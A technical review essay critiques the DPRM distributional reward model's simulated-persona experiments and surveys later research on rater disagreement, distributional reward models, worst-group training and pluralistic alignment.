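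The cross-entropy version trailed Bradley-Terry with six of the seven simulated judges and led by less than a point with human judges. This does not prove that it was worse, because similar systems can split first-place votes. Suppose 60 of 100 judges preferred all three DPRM responses to the Bradley-Terry one, but divided evenly over which of the three was best. Each DPRM version would get 20 first places and Bradley-Terry could get 40, even though it lost to each of them head to head. The optimal transport version won despite this disadvantage. The judges ranked all five responses, so Li and colleagues could have reported head-to-head results, but they published only the first places.

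The Wasserstein version makes the results harder to interpret. If its loss really was the same as the optimal transport loss, the 7.8-point gap between the two versions with human judges came from chance, in the training or in the voting. That gap is more than half of the optimal transport version's 12.7-point lead over Bradley-Terry.

### The missing control

The personas that helped label the training data, such as a scientist or a teenager played by a commercial model, also judged the results. A policy that has learned these personas' preferences should do well when they judge it. The human votes avoid this circularity, but they don't show why DPRM won.

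One possible reason for DPRM's better results is that it learned from the detailed ratings of a much stronger language model, while conventional Bradley-Terry training uses only people's choices. Small models often improve when they learn from a stronger one, whatever form the training data takes, so the improvement may not come from modeling distributions.

The experiments lack a control in which an ordinary single-score reward model is trained on the averages of the same simulated ratings. This model would benefit from the stronger model just as DPRM does, and would differ only in not predicting a distribution. If it trained equally good policies, predicting the distribution would have added nothing. If it trained worse ones, that would support the idea that predicting a distribution helps a model estimate the average, as Talebi and Milanfar found with photographs.

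The comparison between DPRM's own losses does use the same ratings for each. People put the optimal transport version first 29.7% of the time and the cross-entropy version 17.8%, which is some evidence for the transport loss. But Li and colleagues report only one policy for each loss, so the difference could come from chance variation between training runs.

The KL penalty may also have restrained some policies more than others. DPRM's rewards lie between −3 and 1, while Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed range. The same β restrains a policy less when the rewards are more spread out, and Li and colleagues do not report how they set β for each reward model.

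Outsiders would have trouble settling these questions, because the paper links to no code or ratings, and nobody appears to have published a replication. The prompt for the initial guess lists "helpful, harmful" second, whereas the reward table lists "neutral helpful, harmless" second. Li and colleagues presumably reordered the shares, but readers would need the code to check. If they did not, the model's "helpful, harmful" share would have earned 0.5 instead of −1. Later researchers have tended to compare their work with other methods. For example, *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses the distributional reward models QRM, URM and LDL-Reward as baselines, but not DPRM.

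### Can a language model stand in for a crowd?

Li and colleagues acknowledge that simulated ratings have inherent biases, and they leave collecting real ones to future work. They defend the simulated ratings on grounds of cost and because earlier studies, including one from Anthropic, had successfully used language models as raters. They also argue that the personas correct biases in the initial guess. But the corrections also came from a language model, either the same one or another, so any bias shared by the guess and the corrections would remain.

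Recent research suggests that simulation works much better for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (October 2026), Ding, Gao and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B, predict which of two responses each of many personas would prefer. On their scale, perfect prediction scores 100% and answering "fifty-fifty" every time scores 75%. The model averaged about 82%, but it scored only 77 to 78% for the worst-predicted tenth of personas, barely better than always answering "fifty-fifty".

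They then replaced a fifth of the predicted labels with true ones, favouring a designated group and the personas that the model predicted badly. Policies trained on this mixture achieved 75 to 86% of the average improvement that using only true labels would have produced. A modest amount of human data might therefore have corrected much of the error in DPRM's simulated crowd. However, the "true" labels were also synthetic, so the experiment mostly measures how well one model predicts another's role-play.

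*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated judgements with those of real people, using the same Anthropic dataset as DPRM. Thirty-two trained raters compared pairs of responses and could choose either one or "neutral", so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Language models with no information about the rater matched individual judgements 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness. Accuracy rose to 58% and 56% in the best setup, which gave the model eight of the rater's earlier judgements with spoken explanations. The study did not measure how often people would repeat their own judgements, so the highest achievable accuracy is unknown.

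DPRM needs to know what share of the crowd makes each judgement, and the models' errors about individual raters probably would not cancel out in those shares. The more often a rater disagreed with the others, the worse the models predicted that rater (the correlation was −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness), so a crowd simulated in this way is likely to show too little dissent.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 open-weight models to rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. They then measured the transport distance between the whole distributions of the models' ratings and those of real groups. Without a demographic description, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Adding a description moved the models' ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups,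 most strongly on offensiveness.

In one of their examples, four women rated a Reddit comment. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When the researchers told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge as a woman, it put 84% on "not offensive at all" and about 1% on the two most offensive levels combined. Four raters are too few to prove much, but the example shows how a persona can reduce a divided group to one opinion. DPRM's personas specify jobs and temperaments more than demographic groups, so the findings may not fully apply to them.

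Detailed personas may not add much variety. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) reports that personas with no features produced preferences very similar to those of detailed ones. Li and colleagues' seven personas may therefore have had similar tastes, so the optimal transport version's success with all seven is weaker evidence for their conclusion that it suits many kinds of people.

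The personas may even have made DPRM's labels worse than the initial guess alone. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) cites research in which language models described the distribution of a group's opinions more accurately than they reproduced it through role-play.

Better simulation is possible. Cunningham (2026), in *Persona Generators*, used a language model to evolve programs that write sets of personas, aiming to cover the full range of human traits and opinions, including rare ones. The resulting populations matched real distributions of traits better than those produced by methods designed to match human statistics. Realistic traits don't guarantee realistic ratings, but such populations should still simulate raters better than seven handwritten characters do.

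Training on real answers also helps. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the distribution of Americans' answers to about a thousand survey questions. On new questions, training reduced the model's average transport distance from the public's answers from 0.22 to 0.13. Making all the original model's answers less confident by the same factor reduced the distance to 0.17, so about half of the improvement was possible without learning anything about particular questions. Real ratings of chatbot responses are also available in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which includes 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses.

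## Later work on human disagreement and the limits of averaging

Li and colleagues tested DPRM on a simulated crowd, so they learned little about how real people disagree about a chatbot's answers. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied this with two datasets that keep every rater's judgement. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a higher score as a preference. They called a pair divided if people disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

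Most of these disagreements came from taste or unclear prompts. The researchers sorted samples of divided pairs by cause and found that the most common was response length, a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters disagreed about whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word one was better. Unclear prompts were a factor in about a fifth of each sample, and errors in the responses were a factor in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, but the figures are evidence against treating minority votes as mistakes, as Bradley-Terry training in effect does.

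Zhang and colleagues also trained an ordinary single-score reward model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where people agreed and 1.34 points where they strongly preferred opposite responses. A policy trained on those scores would learn to favour one side almost as firmly as if everyone agreed. Language models acting as judges also named a winner about as often in MultiPref pairs where people were divided (73.8%) as in those where people shared a clear preference (73.1%). This is another reason for caution about the simulated judges in the DPRM experiments.

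### Reward models trained on real ratings

One of Zhang and colleagues' reward models is similar to DPRM. It predicts what share of raters would give a HelpSteer2 response each score from 1 to 5, and it ranks responses by their average predicted score. To measure how divisive a response is, the researchers multiplied the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. If the model predicts 20% 1s and 30% 5s, the product is 0.06. An even split between 1s and 5s gives the maximum, 0.25. They trained the model with a loss equivalent to cross-entropy, so the experiment tests DPRM's use of categories but not its optimal transport loss.

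| Reward model | Picks the preferred response | Spots divided pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all ratings | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Single score, all ratings | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean-and-variance, original training | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, revised training | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five categories | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The last column is the probability that a model predicts more disagreement for a randomly chosen pair of responses that divided people than for one on which they agreed. Guessing would score 0.5. The single-score models, whose only measure of disagreement was how close the two responses' scores were, did slightly worse than that. The five-category model did best, at 0.648, but would still get many of these comparisons wrong.

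The single-score model in the second row is close to the control missing from the DPRM experiments, because it learned from the same individual ratings as the five-category model. Its accuracy in picking the preferred response was 1.6 points higher. With 500 test pairs, that gap could easily be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that predicting a distribution improves the average. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) provides some evidence for that idea, using a model that learns a distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. Replacing the model's loss with the Bradley-Terry loss, on the same underlying language model and training data, lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1%.

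Predicted disagreement can be useful even if it doesn't improve the average. Zhang and colleagues used the five-category model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark on which a language model judges chatbots' answers. For 21 of these prompts, some responses complied with the request and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the compliant response every time. A developer could remove such prompts from a test, or have people decide how the chatbot should handle them.

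### A finer picture of opinion

*Diffusion Reward Models*, published in September 2026, describes DPRM as "limited by bin granularity", meaning that six categories are too coarse. Its own reward model has no categories. Instead, a small network refines random noise step by step into a set of scores for the response. Running it 32 times gives 32 sets, which together approximate the range of opinion.

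The researchers also object that earlier distributional models cannot represent opinion with several peaks. That is true of models that use a normal distribution, but DPRM can put half the crowd in its best category and half in its worst. The complaint about coarseness is fairer, because DPRM cannot record differences within a category. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the researchers did not run DPRM and the human ratings they used to check their own model were on a five-point scale.

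For helpfulness, 24.34% of the HelpSteer2 responses received both low and high ratings. The diffusion model's predictions were an average transport distance of 0.804 points from the human ratings, compared with 1.030 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the model did better than that baseline on transport distance but worse on the two other measures. Its predictions had several peaks for 63.2% of the responses with both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6% of those on which raters nearly agreed, so several peaks are only weak evidence of real disagreement.

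Risk-averse scoring, which subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each average before choosing the best of several responses, raised accuracy by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. The spread was more useful for deciding when not to trust the model. On one benchmark, setting aside the most uncertain 30% of decisions raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points.

They also trained policies with the diffusion model and with ArmoRM, a conventional single-score reward model that had learned from the same data. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the policy trained with the diffusion model scored 74.8, and the one trained with ArmoRM scored 71.5. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that predicting a distribution can help training even when the policy receives a single number.

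### What ratings add to comparisons

Two papers from 2026 help show what DPRM's rated categories add. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies mean-and-variance models trained on comparisons. Doubling every mean and standard deviation, or adding the same amount to every mean, changes neither the predicted choices nor the ranking of responses, even under risk-averse scoring. But without a fixed scale, a developer cannot set an absolute limit, such as blocking any response that a tenth of people would score below zero.

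Two coarse quality labels fix the scale. Suppose the labels record whether a response clears a low bar τ₁ and a high bar τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of people for whom it clears each bar. Then

standard deviation = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = τ₁ + z₁ × standard deviation

If the bars are at 0 and 1, a response that clears the low bar for 84% of people and the high bar for 50% has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it clears the low bar for only 69% and the high bar for the same 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. DPRM's shares give the same kind of information without assuming a normal distribution, although its developers had to choose each category's value by hand.

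In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the labels from another reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges. After training on MultiPref, the version with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for Bradley-Terry. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, it scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. As with DPRM, some of the gain may have come from learning from a stronger model. They also found that choosing among responses by a lower quantile gave better results than choosing by the mean. But the judge was another reward model, so this is weak evidence about whether a divided public would be happier.

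*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* addresses a simpler problem with comparisons, which do not show whether both responses are good or both are bad. The researchers added labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" and trained the model to keep its ratings within 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. This cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Average accuracy across four benchmarks hardly changed, so the labels mainly gave the scores an absolute meaning.

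### Two responses with the same average

After a reward model predicts a distribution, someone still has to decide how to use it. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that loss functions act as implicit rules for combining people's preferences. In DPRM the rule is explicit, and a small example shows what it leaves out.

Suppose everyone rates response A "neutral helpful, harmless", while 87.5% of people rate response B "helpful, harmless" and the other 12.5% rate it "not helpful, harmful". A's expected reward is 0.5, and B's is 0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × (−3), which is also 0.5.

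| Rule | Response A | Response B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Majority vote | 12.5% | 87.5% | B |
| 10% quantile | 0.5 | −3 | A |
| Average minus 0.4 standard deviations | 0.5 | −0.03 | A |
| Score from the worst-off group | 0.5 | −3 | A |

DPRM would not train its policy to prefer either response, although one is mildly useful to everybody and the other seems harmful to one person in eight. Ranking by the 10% quantile is more cautious, but if only 9% of people objected to B, its quantile would jump from −3 to 1 and the rule would select B. A developer who uses a quantile is therefore deciding how large a minority must be before its objections count.

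### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the last rule in the table into a training method. They begin with a theorem about RLHF with a single reward model. For each group of people, they compare the trained policy with the policy that would suit that group best. Under their assumptions, the group's loss is at least

constant × ε × (1 − η) / β²

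where η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of other groups, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The guaranteed loss is therefore larger for small groups with unusual preferences.

Chakraborty and colleagues' impossibility result is less dramatic than it sounds. If two groups want different things, no shared policy can be ideal for both, even one trained with their own method. Their method divides the losses between the groups differently.

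Their method first sorts raters into groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps. During policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward at that point and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. The developer does not need to know anyone's age or nationality, but must choose the number of groups and know which judgements came from the same person.

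In a test with raters simulated by GPT-4, a single reward model predicted one group's choices 70.4% of the time when the two groups were equal in size. When the other group was ten times larger, this fell to 42%, worse than guessing. On one pair of groups, the MaxMin policy beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. Single-reward training on an equal mix of the two groups achieved 56% and 52%. The evaluation used only 50 test prompts and two groups built to disagree, so it shows that the method can work, but not how well it would find groups in a real population.

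DPRM could not apply this rule across prompts, because its dataset records only what share of the crowd gave each judgement of a response, not who gave it. For example, if eight prompts were each answered with a response like B, the data would be the same whether a different eighth of the crowd objected each time or the same eighth always did. In the first case, everyone would average 0.5. In the second, the objectors would average −3 and everyone else would average 1.

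Averaging still has advantages. It counts every rating and gives a strong objection more weight than a vote would. It also needs no groups, so nobody has to decide how many there are or who belongs to which. Protecting the worst-off group, by contrast, can greatly reduce the reward for everyone else. If only 1% of people considered B harmful and the rest considered it ideal, its expected reward would be 0.96. The worst-off rule would still choose A, lowering the reward by half a point for 99% of people to spare the remaining 1%.

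### What kind of pluralism DPRM offers

The strongest claim for DPRM would be that it makes a chatbot distributionally pluralistic, so that it gives each answer as often as the population would. But DPRM predicts how people would rate an answer, not how often they would give it. The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

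Suppose 60% of people want a chatbot to answer yes to some question and 40% want no. Everyone rates their own side's answer "helpful, harmless" and the opposite answer "not helpful, harmless". The expected reward is then 0.2 for yes and −0.2 for no. If the starting policy gave each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the trained policy will answer yes 98% of the time. Setting β to 1 happens to bring this down to about 60%, but on a question that divides people 95 to 5, the policy would give the majority's answer 86% of the time.

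DPRM does not make a model steerable either, since the reward model receives no information about which group the answer is for. It may encourage Overton pluralism by accident. In the same example, an answer that set out both positions would receive a reward of 0.5 if everyone found it "neutral helpful", more than a plain yes would. If people found it evasive and called it "not helpful", it would receive −1. Sorensen and colleagues note that people tend to prefer assertive answers, which could lower the reward for balanced ones.

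DPRM fits better with another of their proposals, the jury-pluralistic benchmark. A developer chooses a jury to represent some population, estimates how much each member values a response, and combines the values with an explicit welfare function. One family of these functions has a parameter, α. Setting α = 0 gives the plain average, which DPRM uses, and as α goes to infinity the result approaches the value for the worst-off juror. Other settings need positive values, so suppose 4 is added to every reward, which makes A worth 4.5 to everyone. At α = 1, which gives the geometric mean, B's combined value falls from 4.5 to about 4.1, so A wins.

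None of these functions depends on which juror gave which value, so a developer could calculate them from DPRM's predicted shares without retraining the reward model. People could at least debate the choice of α. Sorensen and colleagues warn that an average can give fanatics too much influence. DPRM limits that influence by setting the lowest possible score at −3. They also warn that people's reported values may not be comparable, and no choice of α would solve that problem.

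In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that anyone who claims pluralism should name the people whose preferences define success, and that an invented persona is no substitute for a sampled respondent. Li and colleagues' simulated crowd does not represent any identifiable population.

### Training on the whole distribution

Li and colleagues propose that future work train the policy on the whole predicted distribution instead of its average. Zhang and colleagues also leave training with distributional rewards to later research. Replacing the average with a quantile or a welfare function would be only a partial solution, because each response would still receive one number and the policy would still learn to favour the highest-scoring responses. Preserving a range of answers would require a training target for the policy's output as a whole, such as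 how often it should take each position.

The nearest attempts each do part of this. MaxMin-RLHF trains a policy on several groups' rewards but uses only the lowest at each step. The diffusion model was designed to capture opinion with many peaks, yet its researchers averaged its samples to get a single reward. Wu and Bodhwani, who reviewed work available by mid-October 2026, describe methods that train language models to match a population's distribution of answers, but these use survey questions, as Jo did. A survey has a fixed list of answers and a known share of people who chose each. Sorensen and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether such data exists for many open-ended requests.
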